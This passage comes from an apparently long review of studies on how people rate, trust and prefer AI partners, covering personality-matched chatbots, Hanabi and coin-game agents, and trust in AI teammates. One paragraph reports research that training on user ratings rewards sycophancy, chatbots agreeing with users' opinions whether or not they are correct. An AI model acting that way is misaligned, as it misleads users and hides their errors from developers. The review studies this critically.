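In the same experiment, introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. In a regression of trust that included both kinds of match, the standardised weight was 0.22 for opinion match and −0.07 for personality match.

In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) concluded that people feel closer to an AI that shares their traits. They ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using GPT-4 in the first two and GPT-4.1 in the third. Every participant chatted with two versions of the model and then rated how close they felt to each.

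- In the first experiment, one version wrote like an anxious person and the other did not. More anxious participants felt closer to the anxious version than less anxious ones did, although participants as a whole clearly favoured the calm one.
- In the second, one version was extroverted and the other introverted. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted version than introverts did. For the introverted version, participants' own extroversion made no difference.
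- In the third, participants filled in a personality questionnaire first. One version then mirrored their scores on five broad traits, and the other had the exact opposite scores. People felt closer to the mirror (d = 0.57), and 64 per cent scored it higher than its opposite.

The second experiment conflicts with Eder and colleagues' results less than it first appears to. Introverts did not rate the introverted model higher than extroverts did in either study, as they should have if people prefer models similar to themselves. Where the two groups differed, extroverts gave the higher ratings, to the extroverted model in one study and to the introverted model in the other. Some older experiments did find a preference for similarity in another trait. Eder and colleagues cite a study by Ruijten in which dominant people preferred a dominant system and submissive people preferred a submissive one,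 though similarity did not make either system more persuasive.

Part of the large effect in the third experiment may come from the questionnaire. Castiello and colleagues averaged six answers into one closeness score. Two of the six questions asked whether the AI was similar to or different from the participant, and another asked whether it understood them. A model that copies someone's personality will naturally score higher on a scale that asks about similarity. Eder and colleagues measured similarity separately from trust, competence and satisfaction. Comparing answers to "I would chat with them again" alone would be more informative, because that item is the closest to willingness to work with the AI.

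A second explanation is that the mirror was more pleasant company. Many people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable, so an AI with the opposite profile is disagreeable and anxious. The mirror wrote far more positive messages (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones. More agreeable participants, whose opposites were the least pleasant, also preferred the mirror more strongly. Under these conditions, even someone whose personality didn't match the mirror's might prefer it.

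Research on cars suggests the same. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* describes a study in which riders felt least safe when they scored highly for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car scored lower. Extroversion and openness, which are less obviously good qualities in a driver, made no difference. One of the researchers concluded that cars should be agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, a recommendation that doesn't depend on the rider's own personality.

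The remaining differences between the two chatbot studies probably mattered too, but it is harder to say how much. Castiello and colleagues' participants talked to both versions, which made the contrast plain, while Eder and colleagues' participants talked to only one. The opposite version in the third experiment reversed five traits instead of one. Personality also shows more easily in a friendly chat than in a short debate where the model keeps taking a side. The models differed, but nothing in either study suggests that GPT-5 was worse at playing a character. When another copy of GPT-5 judged 50 of its simulated conversations, it recognised the intended personality in 47.

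Basu and colleagues included another student's driving style, which suggests a better test. Each person would chat with an AI character that mirrors them and with one that mirrors another participant. The two sets of characters would be equally pleasant across the whole group, so a preference for one's own mirror would have to come from the similarity.

### When agreement wins over accuracy

An AI that differs from the person is most useful when the difference supplies something they lack. An adviser that makes the same mistakes as its user can't catch them. Conversation may work similarly. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a discussion going with a model as reserved as they were. In a shared task, a partner that duplicates what the person does may also get in their way, which an adviser with the same judgement need not do, so results from advice may understate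 the value of complementarity in shared tasks.

People don't always rate an AI highly when it differs from them in a useful way. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the machine that helped slightly more as less useful. They gave these ratings after seeing 25 results one by one, so feedback on accuracy is evidently not enough to correct them.

Eder and colleagues similarly found that people's impressions were a poor guide to which model had influenced them. Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but those who talked to a model that disagreed with them changed their opinions more. Part of this difference in opinion change is expected, because people who already agree with a model have less reason to change their opinion. Random error in the first opinion measure could also contribute, since people who happen to score high the first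 time tend to score nearer the middle the second time, and the experiment had no group that skipped the discussion.

This matters because developers use people's ratings to train chatbots. Eder and colleagues cite research showing that such training rewards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' stated opinions whether or not they are correct. A developer who picked the chatbot version rated highest for trust and competence could end up with the one that agreed most with each user, and would not be able to tell from the scores when the user was wrong.

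## Scores, measured behaviour and impressions as predictors of preference

In the card game *Hanabi*, researchers found only a weak link between people's opinions of an AI partner and measures such as the team's score or how the AI plays with other AIs. Developers could use these measures instead of people's ratings to choose an AI partner, and the second requires no human players. In a coin-collecting game, people's impressions of an AI predicted their preferences better than their own scores did, even when they were deciding whether to play another paid round with it.

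*Hanabi* suits this research because players can't talk and can share information about each other's hidden cards only through hints. A team starts with eight hints and earns more mostly by discarding cards. It scores a point for each card it adds to the stacks, up to 25.

### A learned teammate that people disliked

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AIs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Its training discourages signals that only a copy of itself would understand. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, Other-Play had helped set a record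 for two AIs that had never played together. The researchers therefore expected it to score well with people and people to like it for that reason.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including which agent they preferred and which understood them better. People were divided on the eighth question, about mental workload.

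Some players preferred SmartBot even though they scored much higher with Other-Play. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, but all three chose the strongest preference for SmartBot that the scale allowed.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play worse than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. Other-Play's training also doesn't remove every private signal. Some versions use a colour hint to signal a discard of the fifth card, but a person would naturally look for a meaning in the colour.

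This comparison can't show which of Other-Play's habits people disliked, because the two agents differ in so many ways.

### Measuring eight agents without people

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for measurable properties of an AI that predict how people will rate it. The researchers had a large pool of AI agents play 125 games in each pairing, then tested eight of them with 241 people.

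Some of the measures are scores. An agent's self-play score is its average score when playing with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score here is its average when playing with other kinds of AI. Other measures count plainly good or bad moves. For example, if an agent knows from its hints that it holds the red 2, and the red stack has reached 1, playing that card is plainly good and discarding it is plainly bad.

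Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. A player has 20 possible actions: playing any of five cards, discarding any of five, and hinting at any of five colours or five numbers. If *p* is the share of turns on which the agent uses a given action, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all 20 actions. An agent that always discards its first card has an entropy of 0. One that uses four actions equally often has an entropy of 1.39. If it used one of those four 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the figure would drop to 0.94. Using all 20 equally often gives the maximum, 3.00.

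| Agent | How it plays | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Action entropy | Discards a card it knows would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | Any legal move at random | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.1% of turns |
| HolmesBot | Written rules, with inference about its own hand | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.5% |
| SmartBot | Written rules based on common human conventions | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.4% |
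| Other-Play | Learned, avoiding private signals | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.1% |
| Any-Play | Learned, with a reward for diversity | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.2% |
| OBL1 | Learned, reading moves literally | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.1% |
| OBL2 | Learned, expecting a partner like OBL1 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.1% |
| OBL4 | Learned, two levels above OBL2 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | under 0.1% |

HolmesBot's entropy is what an agent would have if it used about 13 actions equally often. For OBL2, the number is about 17. RandomBot's moves are the most varied, so variety does not necessarily indicate skill.

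Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. They received five dollars plus a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had reason to care how well the team did.

After each set of games, people rated their agreement with eight statements. Siu and colleagues added the answers to six of them into a teamwork rating on a scale of about 35 points. These six statements said that the teamwork was good, the player understood the bot's intentions, the bot understood the player's intentions, the player trusted the bot, the bot was predictable, and the team would do well in future.

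The teamwork rating used as the outcome here combines people's feeling that an agent understood their intent with several other feelings, so it can't show whether feeling understood makes people prefer an agent. People also said which of their two bots they preferred, but the researchers combined this answer with six others, on matters such as trust and skill.

### How well the measures matched the ratings

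The table shows how each measure correlates with the teamwork rating. RandomBot strongly affects the correlations because it plays terribly and people rated it lowest. The last column leaves out RandomBot and is therefore more useful for choosing between competent agents.

| Measure | All agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human player | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
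| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Coordination with the partner's last move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discards a card it knows would fit | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Plays a card it knows will fail | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Plays a card it knows will fit | 0.42 | 0.17 |

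Other-Play and Any-Play had the best cross-play scores but low teamwork ratings. This result is the most awkward for developers, who have often assumed that an AI able to play with many other AIs will also suit people. The researchers point out that the result depends on which other AIs are in the pool.

The paper also states that an AI's average score with other AIs predicts people's ratings better than its score with people does. This is barely true when RandomBot is excluded. The only score with other AIs that still correlates more strongly with ratings is the score with separately trained agents of the same kind (0.23, against 0.20 for the score with people), and it exists only for the five learned agents.

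None of the correlations is large. Each agent has only one value on each AI-only measure, but people who played with the same agent rated it very differently, and even a perfect measure of the agent could not account for those differences. The measures may therefore still describe the agents well.

The small number of agents is a bigger problem. There are seven without RandomBot, and three of them, the OBL agents, come from the same training method. These three got some of the highest ratings, so anything they have in common will correlate with the ratings. For example, their moves are the most varied of the seven and depend least on the partner's last move. People may have liked either of these things, or something about the OBL agents that nobody measured. The researchers say that many of the measures are too closely correlated to separate in a single regression.

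Coordination with the partner's last move had the highest correlation, but the researchers fitted a curve to it, and a curve can follow seven points more closely than a straight line can. They used a curve because they expected people to dislike both an agent that ignores the last move and one that only reacts to it.

The evidence about bad moves is better because it doesn't rest only on comparing agents. Players could press a button whenever they found the AI's last move questionable. In 43 per cent of the plays they objected to, the AI had information showing that the card would fail. Plays of this kind made up about 1 per cent of turns or less in the games between AIs. In 13 per cent of the discards players objected to, the AI had information showing that the card would fit.

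Most of the moves players questioned were therefore not plainly bad by these definitions. Some may have been subtler mistakes, and others may have been sensible moves that the player didn't understand.

Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a useful card on one more turn in a hundred is associated with a nine-point drop in the teamwork rating. This is an extrapolation, because the seven competent agents discarded useful cards on at most half a per cent of turns. The regression also can't show that the discards caused the drop.

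Participants in the 2025 study gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings. The researchers present this as agreement with their 2021 study, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. Experience may explain the difference. Most participants in 2021 called themselves experts, whereas many in 2025 had never played the game. The novices in 2021 also rated the two agents about equally.

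### Agents that reason about their partner

Off-Belief Learning (OBL) trains agents in levels. OBL1 learns to treat its partner's past moves as random, so it infers little from a hint beyond its literal content. OBL2 interprets moves as if OBL1 had made them, and each later level does the same with the level below. The 2025 study compares OBL2 to a person with a simple theory of mind.

The OBL levels play differently. Fukushima and colleagues had copies of each level play 1,000 games together and calculated how often the cards they played should have failed, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. For OBL1, the expected failure rate was 7.8 per cent and the actual rate was 6.3 per cent. OBL2 played riskier cards, with an expected rate of 15.4 per cent, but only 3.0 per cent failed. OBL2 evidently also used information from its partner's choice of hint.

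People rated the OBL agents highly as a group, but this does not show that they like an AI that reasons about its partner, because the group includes OBL1, which does the least of this reasoning. If people liked OBL1 as much as OBL2, the reasoning would not explain the high ratings. The 2025 study's discussion of this result does not give separate ratings by level. OBL2's reasoning also uses OBL1 as its model of a partner, and OBL1 is a poor model of most people.

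### When people misread a hint

A person and an AI can both play sensibly and still misunderstand each other. Fukushima and colleagues measured such misunderstandings in recorded games that people played with Outer, Intentional and Full, the three agents from an earlier experiment on reading intentions. When a person responded to the AI's hint by playing a card, the card failed 30.8 per cent of the time with Outer, 8.3 per cent with Intentional and 7.6 per cent with Full.

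Outer's hints ruled out 39 per cent of the possible identities of the cards in the person's hand, slightly more than the other agents' hints did. But only 44 per cent of the cards they pointed out could be played at the time, compared with 57 per cent for Full and 59 per cent for Intentional. People seem to have taken a hint as advice to play the card, which is a common convention between human players, but Outer often gave hints simply to supply a fact.

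The main measure, the convention gap, is the expected failure rate minus the actual one. For example, a hinted card with a two in nine chance of fitting should fail about 78 per cent of the time. If people regularly play such cards and most fit, the partner must be choosing its hints with the next move in mind.

With Outer, 40.6 per cent of people's plays were expected to fail, about 6 points more than actually did. With Full, 38.5 per cent were expected to fail, 24 points more than actually did. People took similar risks with both partners, but their plays succeeded far more often with Full.

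The misunderstandings lost teams many points. Under the standard scoring rule, which gives a team zero after its third wrong card, people averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional.

Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the other agents remains when their plays are excluded. A more important limit is that the analysis covers only moves. It shows that people and Outer used hints differently, but not that people noticed this or felt misunderstood. The original experiment found little difference in how much people enjoyed the three agents, so a mismatch that ruins the score doesn't necessarily make the game less enjoyable.

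### Warm and competent co-players

McKee and colleagues tested whether people's impressions predict their preferences better than the score does. In their game, *Coins*, the player and the AI each have a colour. Collecting any coin earns one point, but taking a coin of the other's colour also deducts two points from the other's score. If two coins of each colour appear, each side earns 2 points when both take only their own colour, but 0 (1 + 1 − 2) when each takes one coin of each colour.

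The researchers trained a selfish agent, rewarded only for its own points, and a prosocial agent, rewarded equally for both players' points. When an agent took a coin of the player's colour, it gained a point but the player lost more than that. The selfish agent was therefore rewarded for taking these coins, while the prosocial agent was penalised and learned to leave them alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing about half of its moves with random ones.

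After each one-minute round, players rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the AI seemed. They found the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents more competent than the clumsy ones.

In Studies 1 and 2, people said which of two agents they preferred. Study 2 added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. Study 3 used the same rules as Study 2, but people made a real decision about the next round instead of stating a preference.

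The table compares three ways of predicting the answers. R² is roughly the share of the variation that a model accounts for, from 0 to 1. Study 3 uses a different formula, so R² values are comparable only within a study. The odds ratios come from a model that includes warmth, competence and score together. Each is the factor by which the odds of preferring an agent are multiplied when that measure rises by one standard deviation.

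| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| R², player's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| R², which agents the player met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| R², warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Odds ratio, warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Odds ratio, score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Odds ratio, competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | No clear effect |

Impressions predicted preference best in all three studies, and warmth still mattered when score was held constant. In the target-catching game, ratings also predicted the choice better than measures from play. The score mattered too, but the comparison was somewhat biased against it because the screen showed the last three coins collected and no running total, so players had to judge for themselves how well they had done.

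The score also predicted preference better in Study 1 than in Study 2. In Study 1, the AI could take points away from the player, and each point was worth ten cents rather than two, so either the losses or the higher stakes could explain the difference.

Higher perceived competence predicted slightly lower preference for an agent in the first two studies, which makes sense when the AI can gain at the player's expense. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one, presumably because the clumsy one was worse at taking their coins.

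In *Hanabi*, where both players share one score, people seem to view an AI partner more favourably when it is competent. Attig and colleagues had 94 students play with another person, a rule-based AI and a learned AI, and then rate how cooperative each partner was. These ratings correlated more closely with perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84) than with perceived warmth (0.43 to 0.59). Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire, which asks a good deal about a partner's ability to coordinate. Still, the two games suggest that people value competence when it serves their goals.

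The students rated the human partner at 4.1 out of 6, the rule-based AI at 3.7 and the learned AI at 2.4. They found out whether a partner was human after playing but before rating it, which might have raised the human partner's rating but can't explain the large difference between the two AIs. That difference is more likely to be because the learned AI had trained only with another AI and had picked up habits that people couldn't interpret.

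### Deciding whether to play again

In Study 3, where the alternative was to play the next paid round alone, a one-point rise in perceived warmth on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 2.1. For someone otherwise undecided, that raises the probability from 50 to 68 per cent. Perceived competence made no clear difference, with a p-value of 0.44 in the appendix, although the main text describes it as still significant once score was included.

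In Study 3, people's answers affected the next round they played, and warmth still predicted those answers. This makes it more likely that the preferences stated in the first two studies were sincere, although the stakes were low, with an average bonus of $1.25.

Players may also choose a warm agent to earn more money. In Study 3, a player earned two points whenever the AI took a coin of its own colour and nothing when it took one of the player's, so a prosocial agent was the better partner for someone who cared only about money. Controlling for score doesn't rule out this explanation, because the score from a single minute depends partly on where the coins happen to appear, and a player's impression of the agent may better predict the next round's score. To separate a preference for warmth from the desire for money, researchers would need to test which players still choose an agent that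 seems warm but lowers their score.

Each person met a randomly chosen agent, so the experiment shows that the agents' behaviour affected the choice, but not that people want an AI that understands them. Both sides can see from a coin's colour whose it is, so the prosocial agent could leave the player's coins alone without working out anything about what the player was trying to do.

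## What questionnaires show about the link with trust

A player can choose an AI for the next round without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues did not ask their players about trust, so the evidence on how trust relates to the two judgements comes from other studies, most of which rely on ratings. In these studies, people tend to trust a teammate more when they see it as similar to themselves. Researchers know much less about whether people trust an AI more when they feel it understands them, because few questionnaires cover both trust and feeling understood.

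### Students posing as an AI

Georganta and Ulfert had students design a fitness app together by text chat, in 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. For each of two groups of users, the teams made six decisions, such as how often the app should send reminders. Each member had a different job and knew facts that the others didn't, and teams earned more if they pooled what they knew.

Every team had a software developer, and the researchers told just under half of the teams that theirs was an AI. The developer was actually always another student, because AI systems at the time could not hold a natural enough conversation. The researchers trained all the developers, including those presented as human, to write as people expect a chatbot to write. One rule was to stick to the facts and avoid emotions.

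The experiments therefore test how people react to believing that a teammate is an AI, not how they react to a real AI's behavior. Current chatbots could easily play the developer, so researchers could now repeat the study with a real AI.

The teams differed in more than the label, because the students who posed as an AI knew they were doing so. In the two-member teams, these students rated their partner's trustworthiness at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.10 from developers who appeared as themselves. They also felt less similar to their partner (3.75 against 4.04). Both groups were rating an openly human partner, so distrust of AI can't explain these differences. Posing as an AI may have made the students feel more distant, or their conversations may have gone less well, which could also explain some of the partners' lower trust in the supposed AI.

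### From the label to trust

Georganta and Ulfert expected people to see an AI teammate as less trustworthy and less similar to themselves, and to trust it less for those reasons. This is a mediation hypothesis, meaning that one thing affects another through a third. A mediated effect is the product of its two steps. For example, if the AI label lowers perceived trustworthiness by 0.19 points, and each point of perceived trustworthiness goes with 0.69 points of trust, the label lowers trust by 0.19 × 0.69, or 0.13 points, along that path.

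In the two-member teams, the student designer rated the student developer on five-point scales. One of the five statements about similarity was "My team member and I see things in much the same way". Another was about outlook, perspective and values, so the statements cover a broader kind of similarity than playing style.

| Path from the AI label to trust | Effect of label on judgement | Trust per point of judgement | Effect on trust (95% interval) |
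|---|---|---|---|
| Through trustworthiness | −0.19 | 0.69 | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.004) |
| Through similarity | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.22 | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Through neither | – | – | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Total | – | – | −0.25 (−0.47 to −0.02) |

Designers trusted the supposed AI about a quarter of a point less than a human. Trustworthiness accounted for about half of that difference, though the interval for this indirect effect only just excludes zero. Similarity also predicted trust, but designers felt about as similar to the supposed AI as to a human, so similarity could not explain why they trusted the AI less.

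These paths don't prove that the judgements cause trust. The researchers assigned the label at random, so they can attribute a change in perceived trustworthiness to having a supposed AI on the team. But they did not assign perceived trustworthiness or similarity, so the second step of each path is only a correlation between two sets of ratings from the same person. Anything that raises both sets will strengthen the correlation. A developer who replies promptly with useful facts may get higher ratings on everything, and a halo effect would have the same result.

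The statements also overlap in meaning. One statement about trust is that the teammate "will want to listen" when the person talks about difficulties with the project. Someone who agrees with it is also judging the teammate's concern for others, which is part of trustworthiness.

Georganta and Ulfert tried to reduce the problem by using ratings of trustworthiness and similarity from after the first design task and ratings of trust from after the second, but their published figures are inconsistent. In their table, the two earlier ratings correlate with later trust at 0.32 and 0.27, and with each other at 0.70. Together they can account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in trust, but the mediation model accounts for 64 per cent. The table also shows practically no correlation between the label and trustworthiness (0.01). The table and the model may have used ratings from different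 points in the session, though this is only a guess. If the model's ratings all came from the same moment, a designer's mood could have inflated the links between them.

The researchers say greater perceived similarity can foster trust, so they advise organisations to emphasise what people and AI teammates have in common. The advice is worth testing, but neither experiment varied how similar the teammate was. Eder and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it assigned the AI's opinions at random.

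### Teams of three

The three-member teams also included a marketing expert. In these teams, the AI label did not significantly lower people's trust in their teammates, nor did it significantly lower their trust in the team as a whole through its effect on trust in teammates. The estimated indirect effect on trust in the team was −0.04, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01.

One reason may be that the researchers averaged each person's trust in both teammates, one of whom was always presented as human, which would dilute any distrust of the AI. When they looked at trust in the developer alone, they still found no significant difference, but with only 106 teams they could easily have missed a small one.

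People who rated their teammates as more trustworthy or more similar to themselves trusted them more, and people who trusted their teammates more also trusted the team more. The indirect effect on trust in the team, through trust in teammates, was 0.07 for trustworthiness (0.02 to 0.14) and 0.08 for similarity (0.02 to 0.16). Georganta and Ulfert conclude that both judgements raise trust in human teams and in teams with an AI, but they report these estimates only for all the teams combined.

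Two things weaken this result. The study was a registered report, but this analysis was not part of the plan that reviewers accepted before the results were in. The two ratings also correlated at 0.82, so they may largely reflect one overall impression. People gave the ratings before the team had made any decisions, after a chat in which each member had two minutes to describe their role. They had little evidence about how similar a teammate was, and may have liked some introductions better than others.

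### Two scales for rating a partner

Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires that other researchers can use with different kinds of AI and tested them on 409 people in three studies: the 94 students who played *Hanabi*, 182 people who corrected errors in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 drivers who rated the Tesla system that plans routes and charging stops. Only the *Hanabi* players had an AI partner in the full sense.

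The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how well the AI cooperates in a single task. Its statements come from joint activity theory and include "the agent was dependable" and "the agent was able to incorporate information I shared". People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the sense of being a team. Three are about the team ("The agent and I supported each other"), three about the person's own contribution ("I supported the agent"), and three about the AI's contribution ("The agent supported me").

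Attig and colleagues used factor analysis to find out which statements people answer in similar ways. If a few underlying opinions, or factors, account for most of the pattern in the answers, the statements probably measure those opinions. The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that gets closer to 1 as people's answers to the statements in a scale become more consistent with one another.

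The cooperativity statements mostly reflected a single factor, which accounted for 47 to 55 per cent of the variation in the *Hanabi* ratings. Alpha was between 0.90 and 0.96 in every group. The single factor fitted the answers poorly for the version of the chatbot that added sources without being asked.

The teaming scale was less consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.88 for the statements about the team but only 0.37 to 0.78 for those about the person's own contribution. In *Hanabi*, people rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 whoever they played with, but rated their partner's at 4.4 for a human and 2.4 for the learned AI. They evidently thought they had done their part even when the partnership went badly. The game also gives players little choice about whether to cooperate.

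Cooperativity correlated with perceived trustworthiness at 0.57 to 0.76 in the chatbot and Tesla studies. As in *Hanabi*, the chatbots' cooperativity correlated more closely with competence than with warmth, averaging 0.74 and 0.57 across the two studies. Part of the link with trustworthiness is built into the scale, since a dependable and predictable AI is trustworthy almost by definition. Attig and colleagues also warn that people answered all the questions in one session, which can make separate opinions look more closely related than they are. The researchers measured whether the AI seemed trustworthy, not whether people were ready to rely on it.

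### Whether the scales cover the two judgements

The statement "the agent knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me" on the cooperativity scale is close to perceived intent understanding. In *Hanabi*, both players want the same final score, so "my goals" presumably means the player's plans for the next few moves.

Students rated the human partner 4.2 on this statement, the rule-based AI 3.8 and the learned AI 2.5, each about 0.1 above that partner's average for the whole scale. The partner that seemed to know their goals best therefore also seemed the most cooperative in general, and these averages provide no evidence that students judged understanding separately. Players of the target game, however, rated understanding separately from style.

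Neither scale measures whether the AI works in a similar way to the person. Attig and colleagues dropped the nearest statement, that the AI "was able to realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal". It fitted poorly with the other statements, and people felt less sure how to answer it. This is unsurprising because the statement covers both whether the approaches differed and whether the AI noticed, so someone who thought they and the AI played alike had no good way to answer.

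Attig and colleagues suggest that designers use the answers to individual statements to find out what an AI lacks. An AI with low ratings for predictability but high ratings for communication would need different changes from one with the opposite pattern. But people who dislike an AI tend to give it low ratings on everything, so designers would need to look for statements on which its rating is far below its own average.

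### What a single question can measure

Most game studies use one question for each judgement. This keeps the questionnaire short, which matters when players complete it after every round. But a single answer also depends partly on how the player read the question and which moment of the game they remembered. With several questions per judgement, some of these effects cancel out.

The cooperativity scale gives a rough idea of how much a correlation weakens when an opinion is measured with a single statement. If 14 statements together have an alpha of 0.93, the average correlation between any two of them is about 0.49, and so is the reliability of a typical single statement. Random error in a measure multiplies its expected correlation with anything else by the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose people's real opinion on some matter correlates at 0.60 with how much they trust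 an AI. If researchers measure trust perfectly but the opinion with one such statement, they should expect a correlation of about 0.60 × √0.49, or 0.42. This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it treats everything particular to one statement as error.

In the target game, measurement error also affects comparisons between ratings. When two related opinions both predict a choice, the one measured more accurately tends to get some of the other's weight. The difference between the weights for style similarity and intent understanding could therefore partly reflect a difference in how clear the two statements were. Researchers could check this by using three or four statements for each judgement.

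More statements help only if they all concern the same judgement, unlike those in the combined teamwork rating that Siu and colleagues used.

Other game questionnaires do not measure whether players think the AI understands their intent. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 130 people for a study based on *Overcooked*, in which each person played with two AI cooks in five kitchens. After each game, players rated the teamwork, the AI's contribution and the statement "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end, they compared the two cooks on fluency, preference and understanding.

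The last of these questions was "Which agent did you understand with?" Li and colleagues describe it in one place as a question about mutual understanding, but a player could easily take it to mean only how well they understood the AI. Nobody can tell from a single question which meaning players had in mind.

| Questionnaire | AI understands the person | Person understands the AI | AI works in a similar way | Trust |
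|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target game (Mayer and colleagues) | One statement | One statement | One statement | None |
| Cooperativity scale (Attig and colleagues) | "Knew enough of my goals" | "Made clear what it wanted to achieve" | None | "Dependable" comes closest |
| Teaming scale (Attig and colleagues) | None | None | None | None |
| Kitchen game (Li and colleagues) | None, unless players read the last question as mutual | One statement after each game, one question at the end | None | None |

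Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an agent to estimate where its partner is when out of sight and what the partner will do next, and tested it with people and with other programs. Such an agent would be a good subject for a fuller questionnaire, with separate statements to show whether players feel that it understands them or only that it reacts quickly.

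### Trust and contributions to a shared pot

If trust matters, it should affect what people do as well as what they say. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested cooperation in a public-goods game, in which people decide how much to give to a shared pot. Each group had three people and a simple program, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. They analysed the results of 236 people.

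In each of ten rounds, four players each received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. If everyone contributes 100 tokens, each gets 150 back. But a player gets back only 0.375 tokens (1.5 ÷ 4) for each token they contribute, so anyone who cares only about their own earnings should contribute nothing.

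People gave about the same whether the fourth player was supposedly a human or an AI. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than five. The amount people gave depended more on what the rest of the group had given in the previous round.

After the game, players rated their trust on a six-point scale. Those who trusted their group one unit more had given about 3.7 more tokens (p = 0.046). Among players with a supposed AI in their group, each extra unit of trust in the AI was associated with 7.3 more tokens (p = 0.006). Average contributions ranged from about 30 to 50 tokens, so the second difference is substantial.

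Trust was therefore associated with more cooperative behaviour, but it is hard to say which came first. People in a generous group would see large totals, earn more and give more themselves, and could well end the game trusting everyone. Asking about trust before the first round would help to show whether it preceded the cooperation.

Players also saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had given. Some programs gave everything and others nothing, yet this made no significant difference to people's contributions. Someone who trusted the AI could hardly have based that trust on its behaviour. Their trust may have come from being in a generous group, or from a good opinion of AI they held before they started.

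Players' contributions reflect more than trust. A selfish player who fully trusted the others to give would earn the most by keeping everything, so people who give more when they expect others to give more are probably acting out of fairness as well as trust. Players also couldn't choose whether to have the AI in their group, so their contributions don't measure their willingness to work with it.

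### Trusting a partner and liking it

Mutzner and colleagues also found that people who were more accepting of the AI gave less, by 5.8 tokens per unit of acceptance (p = 0.001). They link this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, but aversion should make people who accept the AI give more. Perhaps some of these people were happy to let the AI contribute instead. The result may also come from putting several related ratings into one regression, which can reverse the sign of a rating's coefficient. At the least, a favourable attitude to an AI doesn't always go with more cooperative behaviour.

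Georganta and Ulfert measured cognitive trust separately from affective trust, which is closer to liking. In teams of two, designers reported less cognitive trust in the supposed AI than in a human (3.95 against 4.25), while the difference in affective trust was small and not significant (3.40 against 3.51). People might therefore doubt an AI's reliability without feeling less close to it. However, the teams of three did not show the same pattern. Cognitive trust in the developer was almost the same whether the developer was labelled an AI or a human. The difference in affective trust was larger, but again not significant.

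In the two-member teams, cognitive trust also correlated slightly with team performance (0.18), while affective trust did not (0.04). Of the two judgements that contributed to trust, trustworthiness correlated with performance at 0.16 and similarity at zero. Feeling similar to a teammate may make people more trusting without helping them recognise a useful one.

Researchers could better compare trust and liking by measuring trust and preference separately in the same game. Attig and colleagues recommend recording behaviour, such as whether people follow or override an AI's suggestions. In the target game, researchers could ask players which of two AIs they want to play with next, then have them choose one of the two to go for a fifteen-point target, with players losing the points if it misses. They could then test whether perceived intent understanding and style similarity predict the first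 choice, the second or both.

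## What people say in interviews and open answers

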